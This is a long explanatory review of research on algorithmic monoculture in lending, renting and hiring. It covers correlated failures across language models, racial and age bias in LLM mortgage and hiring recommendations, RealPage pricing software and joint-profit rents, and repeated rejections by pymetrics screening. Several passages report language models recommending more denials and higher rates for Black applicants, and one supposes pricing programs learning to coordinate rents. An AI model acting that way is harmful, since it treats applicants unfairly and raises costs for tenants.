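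But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide flaws that models share. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors looked unrelated, because the method treated any question they all failed as hard. When other companies' models were added, some of those questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's, and the correlation reappeared. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement. They still conclude that there is some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who had developed them rather than which subjects they were good at.

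When two models refuse the same borrower with a short credit history, the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is monoculture, meaning the models share a flaw, a lender with a different model may accept the borrower. If it is difficulty, meaning the borrower's file contains too little information, the borrower needs a lender that considers other evidence, such as rent payments.

### How many people does every model fail?

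You can't tell how many people every model refuses from the correlations between pairs of models. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20 of 100 good borrowers, and any two of them have 8 refusals in common. If those are the same 8 people each time, 8 good borrowers can't get a loan from any of the three. If each pair shares a different 8, every good borrower can get a loan from at least one lender.

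Chen tested how much this matters with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate is uncertain (the 95% range is 3.0% to 8.1%), but the result suggests that an audit based on pairs could miss more than half of the cases where every model fails.

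Gorecki and Hardt (2025) report more reassuring results in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions. They found that the models are similar, but that people are rarely excluded with no recourse. Rewording the instructions made even a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

Models can often make the same mistake and still rarely all be wrong at once. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. One dissenting model is enough to prevent a failure by all of them, and a group of 15 or 50 usually includes one. A borrower who applies to three lenders has far fewer chances of finding one.

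### Job applicants whom nearly every model rejects

Hiring experiments are closer to lending and renting decisions, because the models judge people. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with their own. Two models of average accuracy from different companies differed from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65 between their differences. That probably overstates the models' shared errors, because if the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model appears too generous by the same amount.

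They also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers all used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a different model, about 20% got none. If the models' rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Using different models therefore prevented most, but far from all, of the exclusion. Choosing models from one company, or the latest model from each company, excluded only slightly more applicants than choosing models at random.

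In a version where each employer could hire only one person, the latest models were the best at placing the applicants whom people had rated highest. A random mix of models was more diverse but did worse. An employer or lender that buys the most accurate model may therefore be making a sensible choice, even if it leads to more shared refusals.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested open models from ten companies. The researchers gave each model a job vacancy and two realistic invented candidates, and had it choose one to interview. They varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest race, sex and age. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. If the models' choices were independent coin flips, this would happen about 1% of the time.

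The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the raw models, which had been trained only to predict text. It rose to 17.3% after *post-training*, when developers train a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Most of the increase seems to have come from models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of candidates aged 45 or over and 14.5% of those aged 35 or under.

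Those ten choices all involved the same job and the same rival. A real applicant who loses to one strong candidate may face weaker competition for the next job, so 17.3% is not an estimate of how many people would fail to find work.

The table sets these results beside the two tests that had known answers.

| Experiment | Models | Share failed or rejected | Share if unrelated | Correct answers known? |
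|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 1.6%, by all | Almost 0 | Yes |
| Chen, maths problems | 67 | 5.2%, by all | Almost 0 | Yes |
| Bone and colleagues, job candidates | 10 | 17.3%, by at least nine | About 1% | No |
| Kim and colleagues, simulated interviews | 20 | About 20%, by all | 0.3% | No |

The rates are highest in the experiments about people, but those are the ones that can't separate mistakes from justified rejections. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job.

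### Language models as mortgage underwriters

In the main lending experiment, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2025) gave language models data from real mortgage applications and asked for underwriting recommendations. They changed the applicant's race, either stating it or suggesting it through name and location, and kept the rest of the application the same. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and the gaps were larger for riskier loans.

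With OpenAI's GPT-4, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to get the same approval rate and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate, according to Digital Insurance's *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*. The 120-point figure is a gap in approval rates converted into credit-score points, so even a small gap would produce a large number if the model's approvals barely depended on credit scores. The figure doesn't by itself show how many more Black applicants the model turned down.

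National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reports that telling the models to "use no bias" minimized the gap in approvals. Two lenders using the same model could therefore treat Black applicants quite differently if only one included those words. If a vendor writes the instructions for all its customers, its choice affects all their applicants.

Bowen and colleagues found gaps in several generations of models, which came from three leading developers, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, a conference abstract from the same project. So models from different companies were biased in the same direction, but this doesn't establish that they refused the same people.

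Suppose each of two lenders wrongly refuses 30% of good Black borrowers and 20% of good white borrowers. If their errors are unrelated within each group, both lenders refuse 9% of the good Black borrowers and 4% of the good white ones. A good Black borrower is then 1.5 times as likely as a good white borrower to be refused by a given lender, but 2.25 times as likely to be refused by both. If the errors overlap completely, both lenders refuse 30% and 20%. Researchers would have to compare the models' decisions applicant by applicant to find out which case is closer to the truth.

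Other lending experiments also focus on individual models. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked models to act as loan officers and measured the racial gap in the interest rates each one recommended. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested open-weight models on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that used names associated with Black or white people. The models' decisions looked fair, but racial associations remained in their internal workings.

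Results from older models may not apply to newer ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on job applications. The only 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, while every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. Mortgage results may not change in the same way, since Bowen and colleagues found the disadvantage for Black borrowers in more than one generation of models.

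There appears to be no comparable published experiment on whether language models accept rental applicants. The closest work, *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), studies racial steering, which means directing people searching for a home to different areas because of their race.

### Missing tests on real borrowers

The most important gap in these experiments is repayment data. No published experiment appears to have given several language models the files of real borrowers and checked how many of the people they all refused had repaid. Without that check, researchers can measure how often models agree but not how often they are wrong together. Bowen and colleagues found that the models' recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions when race was left out. But lenders make mistakes too, and a model that made the same mistakes would still match their decisions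 closely.

Loan records leave out anyone whom every lender refused, so a test on past loans would probably understate how many good borrowers are shut out completely.

The set-up of the experiments could make them overstate or understate how often different models refuse the same people. Researchers usually give every model the same instructions and the same file, whereas lenders write their own instructions, set their own cutoffs and often add their own data, which should make real decisions more varied. But the files in most experiments are accurate by design, so the results leave out mistakes that spread through shared credit and eviction records and could lead several systems to refuse the same person.

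Studies that use records from deployed systems avoid these artificial conditions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest such study of hiring, covers 3 million applicants. No comparable study yet examines several lenders' language models judging the same real borrowers.

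## What studies of actual rents have found

Researchers have rent records from thousands of buildings whose landlords used pricing software. In the most thorough study, Calder-Wang and Kim follow US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They conclude that the software made rents track demand more closely. They also found that it moved rents towards joint-profit pricing, but only among landlords who used the same product.

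### Which buildings used the software

No public register shows which landlords use pricing software, so Calder-Wang and Kim compiled a list by hand from lists of users on an archived industry website, vendors' announcements of new customers, and posts by property management companies. They recorded which product each company adopted and in what year. They then matched the list to Moody's yearly surveys of asking rents and occupancy, which by 2019 covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 50 metropolitan areas.

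Adoption rose from 7% of these apartments in 2008 to 25% in 2011 and 34% in 2019. The share of buildings in 2019 was only 25%, because users' buildings are larger. All of the 20 largest management companies were users. By RealPage's own figures, adoption covers about 4.2 million homes, or 10.4% of all rented homes in US metropolitan areas, including houses.

Use of pricing software varied widely from place to place. In Irvine, California, 92% of the buildings in the data used it, compared with 3% in metropolitan Milwaukee. Until December 2017, most users had one of two rival products, RealPage's YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which had roughly equal shares. RealPage then bought LRO but kept running it separately.

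In Seattle, software use was far more concentrated than building ownership. Antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, and they call a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. The total was 61 for building owners and 287 for management companies, but 2,796 when all users of the same software were counted as one firm.

The list has errors. Moody's recorded only the company that managed each building in 2019, so a building that changed managers may have the wrong adoption date. Mistakes like this mix up users and non-users, so they probably make the estimated effects too small. The total looks about right, since Calder-Wang and Kim count 2.42 million apartments and RealPage's disclosures imply about 2.55 million.

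### Recession and recovery

Buildings whose managers used the software were on average 15 years newer than other buildings, and 68% were in the top quality class, compared with 35% of the others, so the two groups' rents can't be compared directly. Calder-Wang and Kim instead take the change in a building's rent after its manager adopted the software and subtract the change at buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area whose managers never adopted it.

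| Year | Users' rent relative to non-users | Users' occupancy relative to non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7% lower | 0.4 points higher |
| 2012 | 0.7% higher | 0.5 points lower |
| 2015 | 2.7% higher | 0.7 points lower |
| 2018 | 2.0% higher | 0.5 points lower |

The lower rents in 2009 are the best evidence that the software helped landlords respond faster, since coordination would have kept rents up. Landlords who used it also cut rents more in cities where unemployment rose more. But only 6% of the buildings had the software in 2009, and the rise in occupancy that year could easily be due to chance.

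Managers may have adopted the software because they expected their own buildings' rents to change. To allow for this, Calder-Wang and Kim predict adoption from how common the software was in the other cities where a management company operated. With this method, users' rents are again lower in the recession and higher in the recovery. But the estimated rent cut in 2009 is about 16%, which seems too large to take at face value, and the estimates no longer show a rise in occupancy.

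It is harder to explain why users charged more for so long afterwards. Using a model of the rental market, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' markups (rent minus cost) were about 50% above the most profitable level in 2009–2011 and 29% below it in 2016–2019. Managers might be slow to notice a recession, but it is less plausible that they still hadn't noticed a recovery in its seventh year. Non-users may have been following a rule such as keeping the building full. Or users may have been coordinating, which would also have made non-users' rents look low. In a boom, comparing users with non-users can't distinguish between these explanations.

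### Neighbourhoods with more users

Joint-profit pricing would make users' rents rise and their occupancy fall as more neighbours adopt the software. Faster response alone can't do this, so the share of apartments using the software offers a better test. Calder-Wang and Kim find the pattern that joint-profit pricing predicts when they compare census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people, within the same metropolitan area and price range. When YieldStar's share of a tract's apartments rises from zero to one half, its users' rents are about 2% higher and their occupancy is 2 percentage points lower. For LRO, rents are 3.6% higher and occupancy is 2.8 points lower.

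Growing demand could also raise rents where the software is common, because growing neighbourhoods attract new buildings whose managers use it. But Calder-Wang and Kim argue that growing demand doesn't easily explain the lower occupancy, since it should fill apartments. That argument is weaker if many of the buildings were new and still finding their first tenants. They also find that YieldStar users' rents don't rise significantly with LRO's share of the tract, and vice versa, which suggests that the two groups weren't coordinating with each other.

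The result is less solid for YieldStar than for LRO. Comparing buildings only with others in the same small part of the city halves the rent effect for YieldStar, which could then be due to chance, while the effect for LRO remains clear. The YieldStar effect could also be due to chance when penetration is measured by ZIP code instead of by tract. At the ZIP code level, each product's share also seems to affect occupancy among the other product's users, but in opposite directions for the two products. No theory of coordination explains this pattern.

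### The conduct test, step by step

Higher costs could also raise rents and lower occupancy where many landlords use the software. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore run a conduct test on buildings in ten cities, including Atlanta, Los Angeles and Seattle. It has four steps:

1. **Estimate demand.** They use rents, occupancy and census data on who rents which kind of apartment to estimate how many tenants each building would lose by raising its rent, and where those tenants would go.
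2. **Infer costs.** These estimates imply one markup if each landlord maximizes its own profit and a larger one if users of the same software maximize their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives the cost the landlord must have had in each case.
3. **Check the costs.** A building's costs shouldn't depend on how closely rival buildings resemble it in age, quality and number of bedrooms. If the inferred costs do depend on this, the assumption about pricing is probably wrong.
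4. **Compare the two assumptions.** The one whose inferred costs depend less on nearby competition fits better. The result is a number that is positive if joint-profit pricing fits better and negative if own-profit pricing does. Beyond about 2 in either direction, it is unlikely to be chance.

The earlier example of two buildings on one street shows why the third step works. Suppose the rent is $1,200 and each building leases 40 apartments. That rent would imply a cost of $800 per apartment if each building maximizes its own profit, but $400 if they maximize their joint profit, so we can't tell from the rent alone which is right.

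A second street has the same rent and the same number of leases, but its two buildings are less alike. A landlord there who raises the rent by $10 loses 0.75 of a tenant instead of one, because fewer tenants would consider moving across the street. Own-profit pricing now implies a cost of $667, which is $133 less than on the first street, while joint-profit pricing still implies $400. Joint-profit pricing fits better, because it would be odd for an apartment to cost more to run just because the building opposite is similar. If landlords were competing, a similar building nearby should push rents down, but rents are the same on both streets.

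| Whose profits landlords might be pooling | Years | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Users of YieldStar | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| Users of LRO | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| Users of both, after the merger | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| Users of YieldStar with users of LRO, before the merger | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

For the period before the merger, the test favours joint-profit pricing among users of the same product, even when Calder-Wang and Kim allow for the possibility that a company managing several buildings sets their rents together. They find no significant evidence that users of one product coordinated with users of the other. This doesn't prove that the two groups competed fully, because the result comes close to significance (1.92) when landlords are assumed to give the other group's profits a tenth of the weight of their own.

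The LRO result fits poorly with the most common account of how the software raised rents, which is that it pooled competitors' nonpublic data. LRO relied on such data much less than YieldStar did, yet the evidence of joint-profit pricing is about as strong among LRO users. Either landlords can reach joint-profit rents without pooling much nonpublic data, or the test is detecting something other than coordination.

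It could do so if the assumption about costs is wrong. For example, local wages for maintenance staff may rise when similar new buildings open nearby. The test also shows only which of two descriptions fits better, and both could fit poorly. It treats each year separately, so it leaves out any gain from holding an apartment empty for a later tenant. Calder-Wang and Kim think this matters little when leases last a year, but it is central to Doane and colleagues' account of apartment pricing.

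### Joint-profit rents without an agreement

Calder-Wang and Kim say in presentation slides that their results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". They had no access to the software's code. They list several ways landlords could arrive at rents that maximize their combined profit. For example, a vendor could program the software to aim for those rents, or pricing programs could learn to coordinate by themselves.

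The software could also underestimate how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent alone. Suppose it raises rents at many buildings on the same day and then measures how many tenants each one loses. Few leave, because nearby buildings have become more expensive too. The software therefore estimates that higher rents drive away few tenants, and it recommends more increases. Landlords all end up charging close to the rent that would maximise their combined profit, without having agreed to anything. This error would also grow as more buildings used the software, so it fits the pattern across neighbourhoods.

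### $25, $53 or $70 a month

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint-profit pricing added an average of $24.90 a month to the markup on each apartment priced with the software in 2019. That is 1.4% of the average rent of about $1,800. The effect differed between local markets: in a quarter of them it was $8.90 or less, and in another quarter it was $36.80 or more. If it was the same for all 4.2 million apartments nationwide, tenants paid about $1.26 billion a year. (The paper gives $1.5 billion, but its own monthly total of $105 million comes to $1.26 billion.)

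The slides also give a higher figure of $53 a month, which assumes that all users of YieldStar and LRO maximized their joint profit as one group after the merger. The conduct test did not confirm this for 2018 and 2019, and the two products still ran separately, so $25 is the better-supported estimate for the period.

In December 2024, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published a much larger estimate of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. It uses rents and a number of apartments close to those in Calder-Wang and Kim, so nearly all of the difference comes from the estimated effect per apartment. It also treats the two products separately, so $25 is the right figure to compare with its $70.

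The Council of Economic Advisers assumed that landlords coordinated, citing an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, and calculated what that would cost. Because it did not test this assumption, the two estimates are not independent evidence of coordination.

The calculation appears in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief*. It starts from two figures in the 2024 draft. A single building that raises its rent by 1% loses 4.79% of its tenants, but if all apartment buildings do so, they lose only 1.93%. For a group of buildings using the same software, the loss is somewhere in between, in proportion to the group's share of the market. If one product prices 20% of the apartments, the loss is

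4.79 − 0.20 × (4.79 − 1.93) = 4.22%

The most profitable markup, as a share of rent, is one divided by this figure. The group's markup is then 23.7% of the rent, and costs are the other 76.3%. A landlord with the same costs who priced independently would charge 96.4% of the actual rent, so coordination accounts for 3.6% of the actual rent.

The February 2026 version revises the two figures to 3.26% and 1.30%. With the new figures, the Council of Economic Advisers' method would add 6.0% in the same example. That would widen the gap, so the revision doesn't explain why the Council arrived at a larger effect.

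The assumption about where tenants go when they leave matters more. Landlords who use the software gain from coordinating only to the extent that tenants who leave one user's building move to another's. The shortcut in the example implies that about 12% do. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that 79% of renters who leave a building in their data move to a home outside the data, such as a house or a small building. If 20% of the remaining 21% choose a building with the same software, only about 4% of all departing tenants move to another user's building. Coordination then adds about 1.9% to the rent, much closer to the 1.4% in the full study.

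The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If 79% of tenants who leave one building leave the sampled buildings altogether, a 1% rent increase at every building should reduce the number of tenants by about 2.6%, double the reported 1.3%. Averages across very different neighbourhoods needn't match exactly, but the discrepancy is large, and the Council of Economic Advisers' method depends directly on the lower figure.

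Both teams call their estimates lower bounds because they leave out rent increases by landlords without the software, who can also charge more when their competitors do. But Calder-Wang and Kim's method pushes their estimate up, because it compares markups at the observed rents and occupancy without working out where rents would settle if coordination ended. Lower rents would fill more apartments, and once buildings were full, the shortage would keep rents from falling further. In the two-building example, the markups differ by $400 at a rent of $1,200, but ending coordination would lower the rent by only $267, or by $100 if each building had just 45 apartments. The example exaggerates the error, but it shows that the $25 estimate is not necessarily a lower bound.

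### German petrol stations

The closest comparison from another industry is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues. They didn't know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose 28% in markets with two stations where both used the software. Doane and colleagues contrast this figure with the effect on rents.

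The 28% increase in margins can't be compared directly with the 1.4% increase in rents, because a margin is only part of a price. If a typical building in the ten cities set rents to maximize only its own profit, its markup would be about $550 a month, and an extra $25 would raise that markup by about 4.5%. By this measure, the effect in German two-station markets was around six times as large. One possible reason is that apartment buildings have limited capacity.

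Calder-Wang and Kim report that Assad and colleagues found prices rose after adoption in markets with two stations, but not where a station had no local competitor. The rent studies lack this comparison. If the software had raised prices just by helping each station judge demand, stations without competitors should have raised their prices too. The increase therefore seems to depend on how rivals interact.

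Assad and colleagues had to guess who used software in their German study, while Calder-Wang and Kim know which product each landlord had. The German results are evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition between neighbours, but they are less informative about what happens when competitors buy from the same vendor.

### Did rents rise more in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods?

An average of $25 a month could hide large differences between groups of tenants. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) compares rent growth from 2019 to 2023 across 583 census tracts in ten metropolitan areas. Its main measure is the number of apartments that five large real estate companies own in a tract, relative to the number of rented homes there.

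Across all the tracts, rents grew faster where the five companies owned more, but the relationship was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The relationship reverses when Ranade compares tracts only within the same metropolitan area. The companies own a lot in Dallas and Charlotte, where rents rose quickly, and little in San Francisco, where they didn't. San Diego is an exception to this pattern, with the lowest ownership share of the ten areas and the fastest rent growth.

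The central finding is that, within a metropolitan area, more ownership by the five companies was associated with slower rent growth in most tracts but faster growth in tracts where Black and Hispanic residents were the majority. Ranade puts the difference at 5.9 percentage points. That figure is high because it corresponds to an unrealistic change in ownership, from no company-owned apartments to 1.7 for every rented home in the tract. Going from none to 30% of rented homes would give a difference of about 1.5 points.

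The design can't establish whether pricing software affected rents, because it measures who owns the apartments, not which software sets the rents. According to the adoption list that Calder-Wang and Kim compiled, all five companies had adopted pricing software by 2008, so rent growth after 2019 doesn't measure the effect of adoption. The pandemic also changed where people wanted to live during those years, and it may have affected the two kinds of neighbourhood differently.

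The comparison also depends on only 44 majority-Black-and-Hispanic tracts. If the cutoff is 60% of residents instead of 50%, the difference could easily be chance. The rent data are for ZIP codes, so neighbouring tracts often have the same figure, and there are fewer independent data points than tracts. Ranade also found a similar pattern with a machine learning model, but it was trained on the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

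The study gives a reason to look for unequal effects. A convincing test would use building-level records of each landlord's software and compare tenants' rents before and after adoption in neighbourhoods with different populations.

### Rents after 2019 and after the bans

Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, before the pandemic and the 2020 launch of RealPage's newer program, AI Revenue Management. No published study appears to have run a conduct test on later rents. The Council of Economic Advisers used rents from 2023, but its method would produce an estimated cost of coordination whether or not landlords coordinated.

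The most direct comparison using recent rents is a student project by Majidzadeh, Davies and colleagues (2025), *Investigation of Alleged ‘Algorithmic Collusion’ In Rental Housing*. They collected listings from the web and identified about 5,000 properties run by management companies named in lawsuits as RealPage customers. They paired each with a property similar in size, age, height, occupancy and metropolitan area. The likely RealPage properties rented for $0.23 more per square foot per month than their matches.

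For a 900-square-foot apartment, that is $207, about eight times the $25 estimate. Much of the $207 probably reflects better locations and amenities, which the matching doesn't account for well. When Majidzadeh and colleagues trained a neural network on the same data and used it to price 50 simulated properties with and without RealPage's software, they found no significant difference in price.

The 2017 merger brought two groups of landlords under one software vendor without changing who owned any building, so a rise in rents where both products were common would suggest coordination. Majidzadeh and colleagues found no consistent effect on rents, and neither did Calder-Wang and Kim in the year after the merger. But because RealPage kept the two products separate, the merger may not have given landlords any new way to coordinate.

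Bans could provide a better test, but most are recent. San Francisco's took effect in October 2024 (City of San Francisco, *Algorithmic devices that set rent are prohibited in San Francisco*). Berkeley paused its ban until March 2026 (Shelterforce, 2025). Philadelphia and Seattle passed ordinances, and the governors of California and New York signed state laws in October 2025 (Rico, 2025).

The court settlements are even newer. The law firm Reed Smith says RealPage had 180 days from the court's order to stop using other landlords' nonpublic data to calculate rents. A court gave final approval to 37 settlements in the renters' class action on October 15, 2026, according to Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*.

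No published study appears to have measured how rents changed after any of these changes. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) reports that asking rents rose by 7.3% in a year in New York and by 16.9% in San Francisco, which both have bans. These figures don't show whether the bans raised or lowered rents, because they don't show how much rents would have risen without the bans. A proper study would compare these cities with similar cities without bans, and buildings that had used the software with buildings that hadn't.

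If landlords had been coordinating through the software, an effective ban should lower rents and raise occupancy most in the neighbourhoods where the software was most widely used. A finding of no change would be harder to interpret, because San Francisco's ban covers software that uses competitors' nonpublic data, and landlords can still use products that rely on public information. The results for LRO suggest that rents might stay near the joint-profit level even with those products.

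### What each comparison can separate

The studies address different questions, and none can show whether landlords agreed to charge more. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that an antitrust authority with the power to demand the vendor's code and records could find out how joint-profit rents came about, and that a positive conduct test could help justify such an investigation.

| Comparison | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
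|---|---|---|
| Users and similar non-users over time | Faster response from coordination in a recession | Faster response from coordination in a boom |
| Neighbourhoods with more and fewer users | Coordination from faster response | Coordination from rising local costs |
| Conduct test | Joint-profit from own-profit pricing, if the assumptions about demand and costs hold | An agreement from software that reaches the same rents by design or by mistake |
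| Before and after the 2017 merger | The effect of combining two groups of users, if the vendor combines the products | No coordination from products that stayed separate |
| Petrol stations with and without a local rival | Weaker competition from better pricing by each station | A shared vendor's influence from that of separate programs |
| Company ownership and rent growth by race | Differences within a city from differences between cities | The effect of software from that of ownership, location or the pandemic |
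| Cities with and without bans (not yet studied) | The effect of the banned software from national trends in rents | A ban that failed from software that never raised rents |

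## What is known about repeated refusals in lending and renting

No published study appears to have tracked borrowers or renters across firms and measured how many good applicants were refused by every firm. The closest direct measurement comes from hiring.

### One vendor, 156 employers

Pymetrics, which sold screening software to employers, gave Bommasani and colleagues its records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The 41.8% of applications that scored below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 were marked "do not recommend", which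 usually meant rejection.

Most employers had their own models, but all the models used the same data about an applicant. Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against someone for most of a year. Forty-two models served more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same model.

Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 21 (4%) got a "do not recommend" every time. Because the group is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 6%. Of the 35,712 people who made exactly four applications, 10% failed every time, and this figure is more reliable because the group is much larger.

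| Data | Applications per person | People | Rejected every time | Expected if decisions were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics | 4 | 35,712 | 10% | About 3% |
| Pymetrics | 10 | 522 | 4% | About 0.02% |
| Invented résumés | 4 | 318 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Invented résumés | 10 | 124 | 3.2% | 6.4% |

The expected figures for pymetrics are rough because they use the average rejection rate for every position (0.418⁴ is about 3%). Bommasani and colleagues use each position's own rate and also find more repeated rejection than expected by chance, however many applications people made.

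The invented résumés come from an earlier experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies' decisions were unrelated. They suggest that the extra overlap in rejections at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

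This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, and the reanalysis treated résumés with the same name and a few other shared traits as one applicant. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judged them separately and accurately would keep rejecting the weaker ones. Without those differences, rejections of the invented résumés were likely to look independent whatever method the employers used.

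People who keep failing also have more reason to keep applying, so those who made ten applications may include unusually many weak candidates. A simulation by Bommasani and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through 495 models, which produced usable results for 939 applicants. Each of the 939 passed at least 52 models.

But nobody applies for every kind of job, so the researchers limited each simulated applicant to models that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually faced. This left about 145 models on average. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been unrelated.

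Some of the repeated rejections were presumably correct, but the data don't show how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs. A vendor's overall figures can also hide problems at individual employers. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

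### When the vendors are different

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied competing vendors instead of one. They used records of how commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon performed on 11 datasets between 2020 and 2022. The systems recognized spoken commands, identified emotions in photographs of faces, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. Three competing systems handled each task.

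On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have by chance. In one set of speech recordings, they got 22%, 26% and 47% wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%. On many of the datasets, when the best system failed, both of the others also failed about half the time.

When one system improved from one year to the next, cases that both its competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of the improvement. The rest of the improvement was on cases that at least one competitor already got right. The shared failures may have been harder cases, although Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling the examples they looked at themselves. If credit models develop in the same way, more accurate models could mainly help borrowers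 whom another lender would have accepted anyway.

Human judgment may be no more varied than that of AI systems. Toups and colleagues also compared dermatologists with models that diagnose skin conditions from images, and the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped even more than the models' did. However, the models' overlap was greater for darker skin than for lighter skin, while the dermatologists' was about the same for all skin tones.

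### From jobs to loans and apartments

The pymetrics arrangement resembles consumer lending in that each firm has its own model or cutoff but gets its information about applicants from the same source. The hiring study is therefore good evidence that separate models can keep rejecting the same people when they use the same data. Its percentages don't apply to lending, because lenders don't assess applicants with online games.

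Lenders' refusals could well overlap more than employers' do. All lenders want to predict whether a borrower will repay, while employers want different kinds of employees, so even excellent credit models should agree more often than hiring models do. Much of that agreement would be justified. Negative information also lasts longer in lending. A late payment can stay in a US credit file for seven years, compared with 330 days for a pymetrics hiring assessment result.

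Lenders and landlords often consider factors that a score leaves out, such as income or savings, and an applicant can sometimes offer a larger deposit or a guarantor. Job applicants screened by Pymetrics had no such way to make up for a poor result.

Applying widely also costs more in renting. A renter who needed 25 applications, at a hypothetical $50 each, would spend $1,250 before signing a lease. Many renters would have to stop long before that, so they could be shut out even if some landlord would have accepted them.

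### A second score from the same files

Most US lenders report their loans to three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The most commonly used scores computed from those records are FICO and VantageScore (Albanesi and Vamossy, *Credit Scores*, 2024). Mortgage lenders had much less choice of scores until April 2026, when the federal authorities announced that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, would accept two newer models, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. These were the first new score models they had approved in decades (Orrick, *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models*, 2026).

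VantageScore has spread quickly since then. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac first disclosed the scores' market shares in their third-quarter filings, and FICO lost 6% of the market that quarter, according to *FICO loses ‘meaningful’ market share to VantageScore in the third quarter* (Kingsley, 2026). By early October, the three largest lenders all offered VantageScore, according to *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026). *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that by late November, VantageScore's share of that market, where companies package loans for investors, had passed 20%. FICO 10T is further behind. Sinnock reported in September that the FHA was moving towards adopting it in 2027.

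Competition between VantageScore and FICO gives borrowers a second scoring formula, but it is applied to the same credit files. Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) tells lenders that choose VantageScore to order it from all three credit bureaus, which jointly own VantageScore. The loan then goes through Desktop Underwriter, as most loans scored with FICO do.

Fannie Mae still requires the older FICO models for manually underwritten loans, so borrowers with those loans don't get the new choice of scoring model. That is unfortunate, because manual underwriting is the natural alternative for someone whose circumstances don't suit the software.

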